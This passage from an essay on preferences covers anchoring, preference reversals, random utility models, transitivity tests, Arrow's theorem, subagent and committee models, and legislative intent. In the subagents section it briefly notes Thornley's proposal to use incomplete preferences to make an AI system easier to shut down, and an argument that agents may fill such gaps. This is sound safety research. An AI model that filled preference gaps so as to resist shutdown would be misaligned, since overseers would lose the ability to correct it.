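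When people choose between options, they also seem to give more weight to whichever feature they can most easily defend as important. In one study, 67% of participants chose a road safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. A competent survey could therefore have found either programme to be the more popular, depending on which method it used.

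### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found that an irrelevant number can shift all the prices a person is willing to pay. In their best-known experiment, 55 business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers. For each of six products, they said whether they would pay that many dollars, and then named the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

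Their relative prices still made sense. The students with high numbers offered about $28 for an average bottle of wine and $38 for a rare one, while those with low numbers offered about $9 and $12. Both groups offered more for the better wine, so an economist observing either group would have found an orderly demand for quality. Ariely and colleagues argue that this order creates an illusion of stable underlying preferences. It also limits what one can learn from Guala's proposal to vary prices, because a person's purchases may respond systematically to a price change even if the level of their valuations was first set by chance.

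Later experimenters have had trouble reproducing effects of this size. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used the same manipulation and found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, and found that this price had no detectable effect on how much people then asked for the wine. But Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled the available studies and found a moderate effect on average. Arbitrary numbers probably do sometimes move valuations, but a threefold difference is probably not typical. The evidence for preference reversals is much stronger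 than the evidence for these anchoring effects.

### Preferences made on the spot

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while they answer a question, so a different question can produce a different preference. Without a master list to consult, they use whatever strategy the task suggests. They might start from a salient number and adjust it, go by the most important feature, or look for a reason that justifies one of the options. He is describing complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, houses and surgical treatments, and doesn't claim that people construct a preference every time they make a routine choice like ordering a drink.

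Preferences seem to become more stable with experience. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) paid 84 students to listen to unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. They used noises because they wanted something that nobody had preferences about yet. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, some also heard them, and others chose between pairs. Preferences stabilized fastest among students who had faced real trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more money. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that theories of constructed preference describe people new to a kind of choice well, and that standard economics describes people who have experience with it.

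Deciding can also change a preference for a short time. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a short commute or a private office, before they knew what jobs were on offer. The students then chose between two offers with different advantages. When they rated the features again straight after choosing, they liked the advantages of the chosen job more and minded its drawbacks less. Earlier experiments found that most of this shift happens before people decide, so justifying the choice afterwards can't fully explain it.

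A week later, the ratings had returned to about where they started, and in a second experiment with 82 students they did so within fifteen minutes. This return to a usual level suggests that people do have standing preferences. But the ratings were furthest from that level just when the students chose, which makes it hard to infer standing preferences from choices.

Alfano (2012), in *Wilde heuristics and Rum Tum Tuggers*, separates two ways people's preferences may fall short of those in decision theory. They may be indeterminate (incomplete), and they may be unstable, so that trivial features of the situation reorder them even when the person is fully informed. He thinks these departures may be too large to dismiss as deviations from an ideal, and suggests a fallback in which indifference is not transitive.

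Such a pattern arises, for instance, if someone has a preference only when the difference between two options is big enough. Suppose she is indifferent between any two jobs whose salaries differ by less than $1,000. She is then indifferent between $40,000 and $40,600, and between $40,600 and $41,200, but she prefers $41,200 to $40,000. In Alfano's model, preferences between similar options can be unstable and indeterminate, while preferences between very different ones come close to what decision theory requires. This fits the experiments fairly well, since Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched their bets in average value, and nobody has reversed people's preference for winning $4 over losing $4 by asking them to price the two options.

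Bronk and Beckert (2022), in *The Instability of Preferences*, argue that preferences are unstable because of markets as well as minds. Companies constantly introduce products that nobody has used. A buyer cannot rank these by experience or reliable forecasts, so she has to imagine what they will do for her, guided by advertisements, reviews and stories she shares with other buyers. Many goods also involve values that Bronk and Beckert think have no common scale, such as a low price and the protection of the environment. If so, there is no uniquely rational way to weigh these values against each other, and a scandal or a marketing campaign can change how people weigh them.

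This matters for the noise explanation because the changes affect many people at once. Suppose 10,000 shoppers each have an independent 50% chance of buying the greener of two coffees. About 95% of the time, between 4,900 and 5,100 of them will buy it, so a shop can ignore each shopper's randomness. If a news story raises everyone's chance to 55%, sales rise by about 500. Economists who treat a market as one representative buyer with stable preferences assume that individual variation cancels out, and Bronk and Beckert reply that shared stories push many people in the same direction. Their argument is mostly theoretical and gives little evidence of how large these shifts usually are. A news story may also change what shoppers believe about the coffee rather than what they want.

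### A fixed value plus noise

Those who believe that people have a stable core of preferences can argue that a single answer measures a preference poorly. If two readings of someone's weight differed by a kilogram, we would suspect the scales before we doubted that she had a definite weight. We can test this argument by measuring the same preference repeatedly and in different ways, then checking how well the answers agree.

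Willingness to take risks is the best-studied case. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (Bagaïni et al., 2025) combined data on 358 measures from more than half a million people. Some measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, some asked how often they did risky things such as drinking heavily, and others had them choose between gambles or do similar tasks. Both kinds of self-report were more stable over time than the tasks, although stability also varied with age and the kind of risk. Different measures agreed poorly with each other.

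Noise alone would produce some disagreement between measures. Suppose two measures each have a test-retest correlation of 0.5. If both measure one unchanging trait plus independent noise, they should also correlate at about 0.5 with each other. If they correlate much less, they are probably measuring partly different things, even if each of those things is stable. The meta-analysis therefore supports the idea that people have some stable dispositions towards risk, but not that each person has a single risk preference that every method measures with error.

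Economists usually represent noise with a random utility model. Each option has a fixed value v, and at each choice a random disturbance ε raises or lowers it:

U(A) = v(A) + ε(A)

The agent picks the option with the highest U at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and all follow one particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), this gives the logit formula:

P(A) = exp(v(A)/s) ÷ [exp(v(A)/s) + exp(v(B)/s) + …]

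The sum in brackets covers every option on the menu, and s measures the amount of noise. The agent almost always picks the most valuable option when s is very small, and picks almost at random when s is very large. The café customer ordered tea on 60% of mornings and coffee on 40%, so exp(v/s) must be 1.5 times as large for tea as for coffee. This makes tea's value higher by 0.41 times s. We can't tell from her orders alone whether she has a mild preference with little noise or a strong preference with a lot of noise.

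The formula has a well-known problem with similar options. Suppose the café adds a second coffee that she values exactly as much as the first. The three drinks now have weights of 3, 2 and 2, so the formula predicts she will order tea only 3/7 of the time, or 43%. But if she cannot tell the coffees apart, she should keep ordering tea 60% of the time and split the rest between them. Economists can fix this by letting similar options share part of their disturbance.

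More importantly, this customer's disturbances are not random, because her order depends on how she slept. The noise in such a model includes every cause that the observer has left out, and some of those causes may be the competing motives we want to understand. Other models are meant to explain where the randomness comes from. In evidence-accumulation models, for example, an agent gathers support for each option until one option has enough.

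Can noise explain preference reversals? Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a simple version of the idea. Suppose that students truly prefer the P bet in a proportion p of cases. They choose the wrong bet with probability r and put the higher price on the wrong bet with probability s (now an error rate), independently of each other. Then:

Share choosing the P bet = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

Share pricing the P bet higher = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

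As long as students report their true preference more often than not, errors move each observed share from the true share, p, towards 50% but never past it. In the first experiment, students priced the P bet higher only 12% of the time, so p can be at most 12%. But they chose the P bet 51% of the time, which errors could explain only if they chose at random. They evidently did not, because they priced the P bet higher in 17% of the cases where they had chosen it and in only 6% of the cases where they had not. They also said that their preferences were strong.

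This rules out noise in which errors are equally likely in both directions, but errors in prices may be lopsided. A student is unlikely to ask more than $4 for a P bet that pays at most $4, but could ask anything up to $16 for the $ bet. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged 7 cents below expected value for the P bets and $3.56 above it for the $ bets. Collins and James attribute reversals to a combination of random choice and how the question is asked. This explanation is more plausible than noise alone, but it is incompatible with the simplest idea of a stable core, because how the question is asked helps determine which bet appears to be worth more.

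### A different ordering each time

In a random utility model with independent noise of the kind above, one ranking lies behind all the choices. A random preference model instead gives the agent several. Each time she chooses, she draws one complete ordering from a set, with fixed probabilities, and follows it without error. Suppose the café customer draws each of these orderings a third of the time:

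| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering 1 | Tea | Coffee | Water |
| Ordering 2 | Coffee | Water | Tea |
| Ordering 3 | Water | Tea | Coffee |

She chooses tea over coffee under orderings 1 and 3, coffee over water under orderings 1 and 2, and water over tea under orderings 2 and 3. She makes each of these choices 2/3 of the time, so her majority choices form a cycle, even though she follows a transitive ordering every time she chooses.

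The logit formula cannot produce this pattern, because the drink she chooses more often in each pair would need to have the higher value, and no set of values can satisfy that for a cycle. An observer who assumed fixed values with independent noise would conclude that her preferences were intransitive, when in fact they were unstable.

Whether noise explains the shifts in people's choices is the main issue in a dispute over the classic evidence for intransitive preferences. Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) used five gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. Tversky displayed the chances as sectors of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win, and he expected people to choose between them by the prize. He expected people to choose between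 the two ends of the series by the chance of winning, because that difference was obvious. He selected eight of 18 students who seemed inclined to choose this way, and gave them each pair 20 times.

Because the students did not always repeat their choices, Tversky tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should also choose A over C at least half the time. Most of the eight students violated it. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found that only one student's violations were clearly too large to be chance.

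Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to the condition itself. As the three orderings of drinks illustrate, someone can violate it while following a transitive ordering at every choice. They propose a test based on the random preference model. A transitive ordering can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because all three together would make a cycle. However someone mixes transitive orderings, the probabilities of these three choices therefore cannot add up to more than 2:

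P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The probabilities of the customer's three choices add up to 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2, which is the limit. If she made each choice in the cycle 80% of the time, the sum would be 2.4, and no mixture of transitive orderings could explain it. With up to five options, choice probabilities fit some such mixture whenever the sum is at most 2 for every three options, in both directions around the cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that much of the supposed evidence for intransitivity was consistent with transitive preferences.

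Their test is more lenient than Tversky's in some cases and stricter in others. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 55% of the time. Her majority choices are transitive, so she passes Tversky's test. But she chooses C over A 45% of the time, and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.45 = 2.25, which is above the limit of 2, so she fails theirs.

Passing the test does not show that someone's choices come from transitive orderings. With three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of choice probabilities pass, so an agent who sometimes follows a cycle could easily pass too. Regenwetter and colleagues do establish that the evidence for cycles is weaker than it looked. But they defend transitivity only by allowing the agent's ranking to change from one choice to the next. For someone with competing motives, this may be the right description. Each ordering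 might be the one she has when a particular motive is strongest. "She prefers tea to coffee" would then be true on some occasions and false on others, and there may be no single ordering that deserves to be called hers.

### The inner rational agent

Economists who want to advise people or design policies often need to know more than how likely someone is to choose each option. When a person's choices shift with irrelevant details, they may assume that she has a true preference and that errors sometimes prevent her from acting on it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, argue that this treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. They see no general reason to think that such an inner agent exists.

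A diner takes cake when it is at the front of the cafeteria counter and fruit when fruit is at the front. He wanted cake when he saw it, and he may have made no mistake about the facts or in his reasoning, though an economist might say that he really prefers fruit and that seeing the cake first led him astray. If his choice still depends on the display after we correct all his errors, then correcting them has not revealed a preference independent of the display. The same difficulty arises with the bets, where people's choices disagree with the prices they give. To call the prices the error, we would have to assume that the choices express what people really want.

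In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) answers an objection to the view that people are better off when they get what they would prefer given accurate information and careful judgement. As he describes it, the objection is that if these informed preferences are actual attitudes, there is little psychological evidence that people have consistent ones, and if they are hypothetical, it is unclear why satisfying them should be good for the person as she is. Fumagalli replies that the theory sets conditions on preferences, such as accurate information and transitivity, but makes no claim about the process that produces them. An economist can therefore check whether a preference meets the conditions without supposing that a rational agent inside the person formed it. He also thinks these conditions are connected with welfare, since people who act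 on misinformation tend to miss their own goals and people with cyclic preferences risk a sure loss.

As an example, he cites a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Under their method, one option is unambiguously better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices between them vary with the circumstances, the economist leaves undecided which is better for her, unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options. By this standard, the café customer is better off with either tea or coffee than with water, provided she never orders water when she could have one of them. But her orders do not settle whether tea or coffee is better for her, and the diner's choices do not settle whether cake or fruit is better for him.

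Fumagalli's reply rebuts the charge that every theory of informed preferences needs an inner agent. It helps economists who explain shifting choices as a true preference plus error less, because Bernheim and Rangel's method works without specifying a true preference. The method also fits poorly with random choice. The logit formula gives every option some chance of being chosen, so the customer will eventually order water if we watch her for long enough. Once she does, we can no longer say that tea is better for her than water, unless we have evidence beyond her choices that she ordered the water by mistake.

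## Choosing when several criteria or members disagree

A car buyer who cares about comfort, speed and price has three motives, and each may give a different ranking of the same cars. To buy one, she needs a choice rule, a procedure that turns several rankings into one choice. Committees and legislatures need choice rules too, because their members disagree. Only some of these rules produce a preference ordering from conflicting rankings.

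### Three cars and three criteria

Guala gives an example with three cars, X, Y and Z:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

A buyer who compares cars two at a time may avoid the effort of weighing comfort, speed and price against each other by picking the car that wins on most of them. She may find that car X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. Each criterion gives a transitive ranking, but her preferences form a cycle, since she prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If she compares two of the cars and then compares the winner with the third, she will always buy the third.

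Suppose she uses points instead. On each criterion, the best car gets 3 points, the next 2 and the worst 1. She multiplies each car's points by the criterion's weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.5 for comfort, 0.3 for speed and 0.2 for price, X scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3.

| Weights on comfort, speed and price | X | Y | Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | X, Y, Z |
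| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | Y, Z, X |
| One third each | 2 | 2 | 2 | Three-way tie |

The criteria conflict as much as before, but she now has an ordering because each car has a single score and scores cannot form a cycle. So conflicting motives can still produce a preference ordering, depending on the choice rule.

It also depends on whether the weights stay the same. If the buyer moves just over a third of the way from the first set of weights to the second, Y overtakes X. If she uses the first set to compare X with Y, and the second set for the other two comparisons, she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The shortcut produced the same cycle, but here she added up the scores correctly every time.

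The mathematician Kenneth May looked for such cycles in an experiment with 62 college students. They chose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Each partner beats one of the others on two criteria out of three, as with the cars. The students chose x over y by 39 to 23, y over z by 57 to 5, and z over x by 33 to 29, so their majority choices formed a cycle. Seventeen students (27%) also made this cycle individually, which the shortcut predicts, and none made the opposite one. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that in many economic situations utility theory does not even approximate people's preferences.

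That goes further than the experiment supports. The other 45 students chose transitively, and everyone faced each pair only once. A student who ranked the partners x, y, z but slipped once, by choosing z over x, would seem to have a cycle. All 17 cycles ran the same way, but this is weaker evidence of a rule than it seems, because the opposite cycle requires choosing z over y, which only five students did. To tell a rule from a slip, an experimenter has to repeat the questions. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, presented each choice 60 times over 30 sessions to estimate each person's error rate separately from their preferences.

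### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

Could a better rule turn any set of conflicting rankings into an ordering? In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about voting that also applies to this question, if we treat a person's criteria as the voters. He set four conditions, which for the car buyer would be:

- The rule gives a complete and transitive ranking of the cars, however the criteria rank them.
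- If every criterion ranks one car above another, the rule does too.
- The rule's ranking of two cars depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- No single criterion settles every comparison regardless of the others.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more options. The shortcut violates the first, and a buyer who goes by comfort and uses the other criteria only to break ties violates the fourth.

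The points system violates the third condition, context independence. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for comfort and 0.3 each for speed and price. X then scores 2.1, Y 2.0 and Z 1.9, so the buyer ranks X above Z. If the dealer sells Y to someone else, the buyer has two cars left, and on each criterion the better one gets 2 points and the other 1. X now scores 1.4 and Z 1.6, so she now prefers Z to X. The only change is that a car she was not going to buy is gone.

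Guala's cars also illustrate the main step in a common proof of the theorem. Suppose a rule meets the first three conditions and always follows comfort and speed when they agree, even if price ranks the cars the other way. Comfort and speed both rank X above Y, so the rule must too. If it also ranks X above Z, it follows comfort against both speed and price. Otherwise, Z is at least level with X and therefore above Y, so the rule follows speed against both comfort and price. Either way, one criterion overrules the other two, and by the third condition it does so whenever the criteria rank that pair of cars in the same way. A longer argument extends this to every pair, so the rule breaks the fourth condition.

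The theorem is less worrying for one person than it may seem, because its first condition requires a rule that works for every possible set of rankings. A buyer only needs one that works for the cars she might buy. With three criteria and no ties, the shortcut of picking the winner on most criteria orders three cars without a cycle if at least one of them is not the worst on any criterion.

The theorem also assumes that the rule uses nothing but rankings. It can take account of X being more comfortable than Y, but not of how much more comfortable. Suppose the buyer can put the differences in dollars:

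| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, compared with the least comfortable car | $3,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Speed, compared with the slowest car | $500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Saving, compared with the most expensive car | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $3,500 | $3,000 | $2,500 |

She now has an ordering, and it doesn't change if the dealer sells Y. But the amounts must be comparable across criteria. In 1970, Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if we can measure strength of preference on each criterion but have no common unit.

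A common unit is easier to find for one person's criteria than for several people's preferences, because one person can ask herself how much speed she would give up for more comfort. But her answer may be unstable, as the experiments with social security numbers suggest, and some values may have no common scale.

### What to choose when preferences form a cycle

Someone whose preferences form a cycle still has to choose something. The most permissive rule, which Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1972, allows any option in the cycle unless the agent prefers something outside the cycle. Suppose the dealer offers a fourth car, identical to X but $50 more expensive. It still beats Y on comfort and speed, and Z still beats it on speed and price, so it joins the cycle. Schwartz's rule allows the buyer to choose it, although she could buy X for $50 less.

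In *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, Thoma (2024) points to a stricter rule that Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980 for majority voting. Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and also prefers A to every option she likes less than B. Under Miller's rule, she must not choose a covered option. X covers its overpriced copy because she prefers X both to the copy and to Y, the only car she likes less than the copy. Nothing covers X, Y or Z, so she may choose any of those three.

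If the agent applies the rule to a whole series of choices, it also protects her from most money pumps, because the outcome in which she has lost money for nothing is usually covered. She must then sometimes turn down the option she prefers of the two in front of her. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that people also sort outcomes into categories such as "good" and "terrible", and that rationality requires them not to end up in a worse category than necessary. Thoma replies that Miller's rule avoids the same disasters using preferences alone.

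But Thoma doesn't think preferences are the ultimate standard either. She says that when a choice is difficult, people start with what counts for and against each option and form a preference only near the end, and that preference can be mistaken. Suppose the buyer came to prefer the overpriced copy to X. If being rational meant serving her preferences, she ought to buy the copy, which is absurd. Her preference is a mistake because it misrepresents what she cares about, which is comfort, speed and price. This is a good reason to treat an agent's criteria as more basic than her ranking, at least when those criteria are clear.

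### Subagents with a veto

Another rule gives every criterion or member a veto. Suppose an agent consists of two subagents, which are parts with their own preferences. The agent swaps what it has for something else only if both subagents gain. Option A is worth 1 to the first subagent and 3 to the second. Option B is worth 3 and 1, and A+, an improved version of A, is worth 2 and 4.

| Swap | First subagent | Second subagent | Result |
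|---|---|---|---|
| A for A+ | Gains 1 | Gains 1 | Both agree |
| A for B | Gains 2 | Loses 2 | The second refuses |
| B for A | Loses 2 | Gains 2 | The first refuses |
| B for A+ | Loses 1 | Gains 3 | The first refuses |
| A+ for B | Gains 1 | Loses 3 | The second refuses |

The agent will swap A for A+, but it won't swap B for A+, and it never swaps A for B or B for A. It isn't indifferent between A and B, because it would then swap B for A+. Its ranking is therefore incomplete.

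John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a committee whose members must all approve any change is a useful model of people and markets. A common argument is that an agent must either maximise a utility function or waste resources. Wentworth's counterexample is an agent that prefers mushroom pizza when it has mushroom and pepperoni when it has pepperoni. No utility function describes this agent, but it never pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, so nobody can exploit it in that way. It behaves like a committee in which one member wants mushroom and the other wants pepperoni. Wentworth adds that any preferences over a finite set of options correspond to some committee of this kind, provided they contain no cycle.

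The model also covers preferences that depend on the past. In another of his examples, a traveler prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states. The traveler can't swap one for the other, so he doesn't need to rank them. Similarly, whether the traders in a market will, as a group, accept coffee for tea depends on which of them became rich earlier, even if today's prices are the same.

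The model fits people less well. It describes when an agent will give up something it has, but a café customer starts with no drink. If both her motives favour any drink over none, she should accept whichever one the waiter offers first and then refuse to exchange it. Our customer instead orders according to how she slept, which suggests that her motives vary in strength rather than acting as fixed vetoes. People can also override a motive without satisfying it in some other way, as when someone opens a bottle of wine despite having resolved not to drink.

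### Would the subagents make a deal?

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares with persuading him that subagents with vetoes would do better to sign a contract. In the example above, the second subagent could agree to let the agent swap A for B, and the first to let it swap B for A+. If both swaps happen, the agent moves from A to A+ and each subagent gains 1.

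The deal is risky if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Suppose the agent plays 100 rounds with at most one swap in each, starting half of them with A and half with B. When it starts with A, someone offers it B in 20 of the 50 rounds. When it starts with B, someone offers it A+ every time.

| | Rounds ending with A | Rounds ending with B | Rounds ending with A+ | First subagent's total | Second subagent's total |
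|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 30 | 20 | 50 | 190 | 310 |
| The second gives up its veto, and the first has a 40% chance of having to | 30 | 50 | 20 | 220 | 220 |

The first subagent would refuse to give up its veto outright, because it would lose B too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the subagents draw lots when they sign. If the first subagent has a 40% chance of losing its veto, the agent gets B as often as before, on average, and gets A+ instead of A in 20 rounds, so both subagents expect to gain.

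Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has an incentive to fill such gaps until a utility function describes its preferences. They wrote partly in response to Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using gaps in an AI system's preferences to make it easier to shut down, and they think his proposal needs a way around their argument. They also conclude that if a market has no single utility function, someone should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts.

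The argument has a weakness that Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. The subagents look only one swap ahead when they use their vetoes, but they think about future swaps when they sign. That makes sense if a designer, or evolution, sets the agent's preferences in advance and the agent follows them without looking ahead. It makes less sense for an agent that can plan. Suppose the agent has A and knows that if it takes B, it can then swap B for A+. Both subagents prefer A+ to A, so they can agree to the two swaps as a package. More generally, the agent can refuse any plan if another available plan is better for both subagents, and otherwise choose freely. It then never misses a gain for both subagents, even though it still doesn't rank A against B. A short-sighted agent misses A+ but never finds out, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

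One might answer that the planning agent still fills the gaps in its preferences, but slowly. If it has given up A for B, it must later refuse to swap B for something slightly worse than A, or it will end up worse off than when it had A. Its past choices therefore come to guide it much as a preference would, but only in situations where it could otherwise end up worse off. Elsewhere it can still choose either A or B.

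The subagents may also fail to agree on a contract. In the example, the second subagent loses 2 each time the agent swaps A for B and gains 3 each time it swaps B for A+. It will refuse to sign unless it expects more than two swaps to A+ for every three swaps to B, and the first subagent may not be able to convince it that this will happen. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might solve this. Private information is another obstacle. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only what the goods are worth to themselves, there is often no voluntary arrangement that secures every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Some choices are also irreversible. If two people are stranded and a boat can take only one of them, whoever stays behind cannot be compensated later.

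For a single person, the biggest difficulty is that motives can't make agreements with each other. Someone who wants both to be alert and to sleep well can adopt a rule, such as no coffee after noon, and it will work like a contract if she keeps to it. But gaps in her ranking may exist because she knows too little about the options or has never compared them, so they are not evidence that she contains subagents.

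### Committees and legislatures

The members of a committee can negotiate, but that doesn't guarantee that the committee has an ordering. Guala describes a university hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Member 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| Member 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

University rules require the committee to compare candidates two at a time by majority vote. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. If the committee votes on Smith and Jones first, Brown wins the job. If it starts with Jones and Brown, Smith wins, and if it starts with Brown and Smith, Jones wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the winner. Saying that the committee preferred Brown may only mean that the chair kept Brown until last.

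The votes do not reliably reveal the members' preferences either. Suppose the committee votes first between Smith and Jones. If everyone votes sincerely, Brown gets the job, which is Member 1's worst outcome. Member 1 can prevent this by voting for Jones in the first round, since Jones will then beat Brown in the second. An observer would conclude that Member 1 prefers Jones to Smith, when the opposite is true.

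Guala thinks that even a committee's beliefs depend on its rules. The committee gets its information from CVs, letters and interviews, and the weight it gives to a letter may depend on whether the rules allow the letter into the file, or on an alliance between members. The committee may have to ignore something that all its members know.

Disagreement on a committee does not usually produce a cycle. Three members can rank three candidates in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only 12 of these give a majority cycle. If all are equally likely, the chance is 1 in 18. Cycles are even rarer when members agree on what the issue is. Suppose three members are setting a budget and want to spend $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000, and each prefers amounts closer to their own. Then $20,000 beats every other amount in a majority vote, because the members who want $20,000 and $40,000 both prefer it to any lower amount,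 and the members who want $10,000 and $20,000 both prefer it to any higher amount. The committee acts as if it had the middle member's preferences.

Legislatures vote on bills that combine many issues, where cycles are harder to rule out. This matters in court because judges often interpret an unclear statute by asking what the legislature intended. In his 1992 article "Congress is a 'They', not an 'It'", the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle called legislative intent an oxymoron. Members of a majority may vote for a bill for different reasons. A different majority might also have chosen another bill over the one that passed if the agenda had allowed that vote. On this view, Congress, like the hiring committee, has no single preference to discover.

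One reply is that legislatures have procedures for dealing with this. McNollgast's *Legislative Intent* examines how legislators organise their work to solve two problems that sceptics commonly raise, that majority rule is chaotic and that members may misrepresent what they want. If committees and party leaders control which bills reach a vote, majority decisions can be fairly stable. But that stability comes partly from the people who control the agenda, so their preferences may be the ones that explain the result.

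In *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, Doerfler (2017) agrees with Shepsle that legislative intent is a fiction but gives a different reason. He thinks the main difficulty is that Congress lacks the kind of delegation found in a corporation, not that it has many members whose intentions must be added up. Groups can have shared intentions if they have the right structure. Doerfler's account explains better than Shepsle's why we readily attribute plans to companies, since a company's shareholders and directors disagree too.

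A court may be able to use legislative intent without settling whether it exists. *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* distinguishes a realist view, in which intentions help cause a statute to pass, from an instrumentalist view, in which we posit an intention to make sense of the statute. A realist who identifies Congress's intent with that of the majority or the median member has to answer Shepsle's argument. An instrumentalist needs only a statute that one consistent author could have written, though a bill full of compromises may not meet even that standard.

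### Governments and firms as agents

Governments are a harder case because their officials bargain as well as vote. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison studied the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States blockaded Cuba after discovering Soviet missiles there. The usual explanation treats the government as a single agent that compared options such as a blockade and an air strike, then chose the best. Allison's alternative, now known as the bureaucratic politics model, treats the decision as the result of bargaining between officials with different jobs, information and interests. They may end up with a policy that none of them would have chosen alone. If so, changing who attends the meetings could change the policy, even if nobody changes their mind.

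Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that this understates the power of the president, who appoints most of the officials and decides whose advice counts. If the president's ranking settles every decision, the government can have a consistent ordering. Arrow's fourth condition rules out this arrangement, but a government that accepts it may satisfy his other conditions. The better description probably depends on the decision, because presidents pay close attention to a nuclear crisis and leave most other matters to their departments.

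Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent without letting one member decide everything. The difficulty they address is about judgements as well as preferences. Suppose the hiring committee will hire Jones only if she is both a good teacher and a good researcher:

| | Good teacher? | Good researcher? | Hire her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
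| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but for each requirement a majority thinks Jones meets it, and a majority also thinks the committee should not hire her. A group that settles each question by majority vote can therefore contradict itself even if no member does.

List and Pettit think that a group can avoid this by changing how it makes decisions. For example, the committee could vote only on the two requirements and let the decision follow from them. It would then hire Jones, although two of its three members think it should not. List and Pettit argue that we sometimes need to treat a group as an agent in its own right, because its view on a question can differ from what most of its members think. This argument is strong where a group reliably keeps its judgements consistent and acts on them, as a well-run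 company might. Someone could correctly predict the committee's decision from its procedure and its members' views on Jones's teaching and research, but asking each member whether to hire her would lead to the wrong prediction.

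## Motives that change strength with delay and attention

A person's motives are less steady than the rankings of hiring committee members, which usually stay the same throughout a meeting. Someone may decide on Monday to skip dessert at Friday's dinner, order it on Friday and regret it on Saturday, without learning anything new about desserts. In effect, she changes the weights on her criteria from one day to the next, like the car buyer whose shifting weights led her into a cycle. The best-developed theories of when this happens concern how soon a reward is due and what the person attends to while she decides.

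### Rewards that gain value as they get closer

People and animals usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. In the 1980s, the psychologist James Mazur found that a simple formula fitted pigeons' choices between smaller and larger amounts of food at different delays:

V = A/(1 + kD)

V is the value of the reward now, A is its amount, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the chooser discounts. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting.

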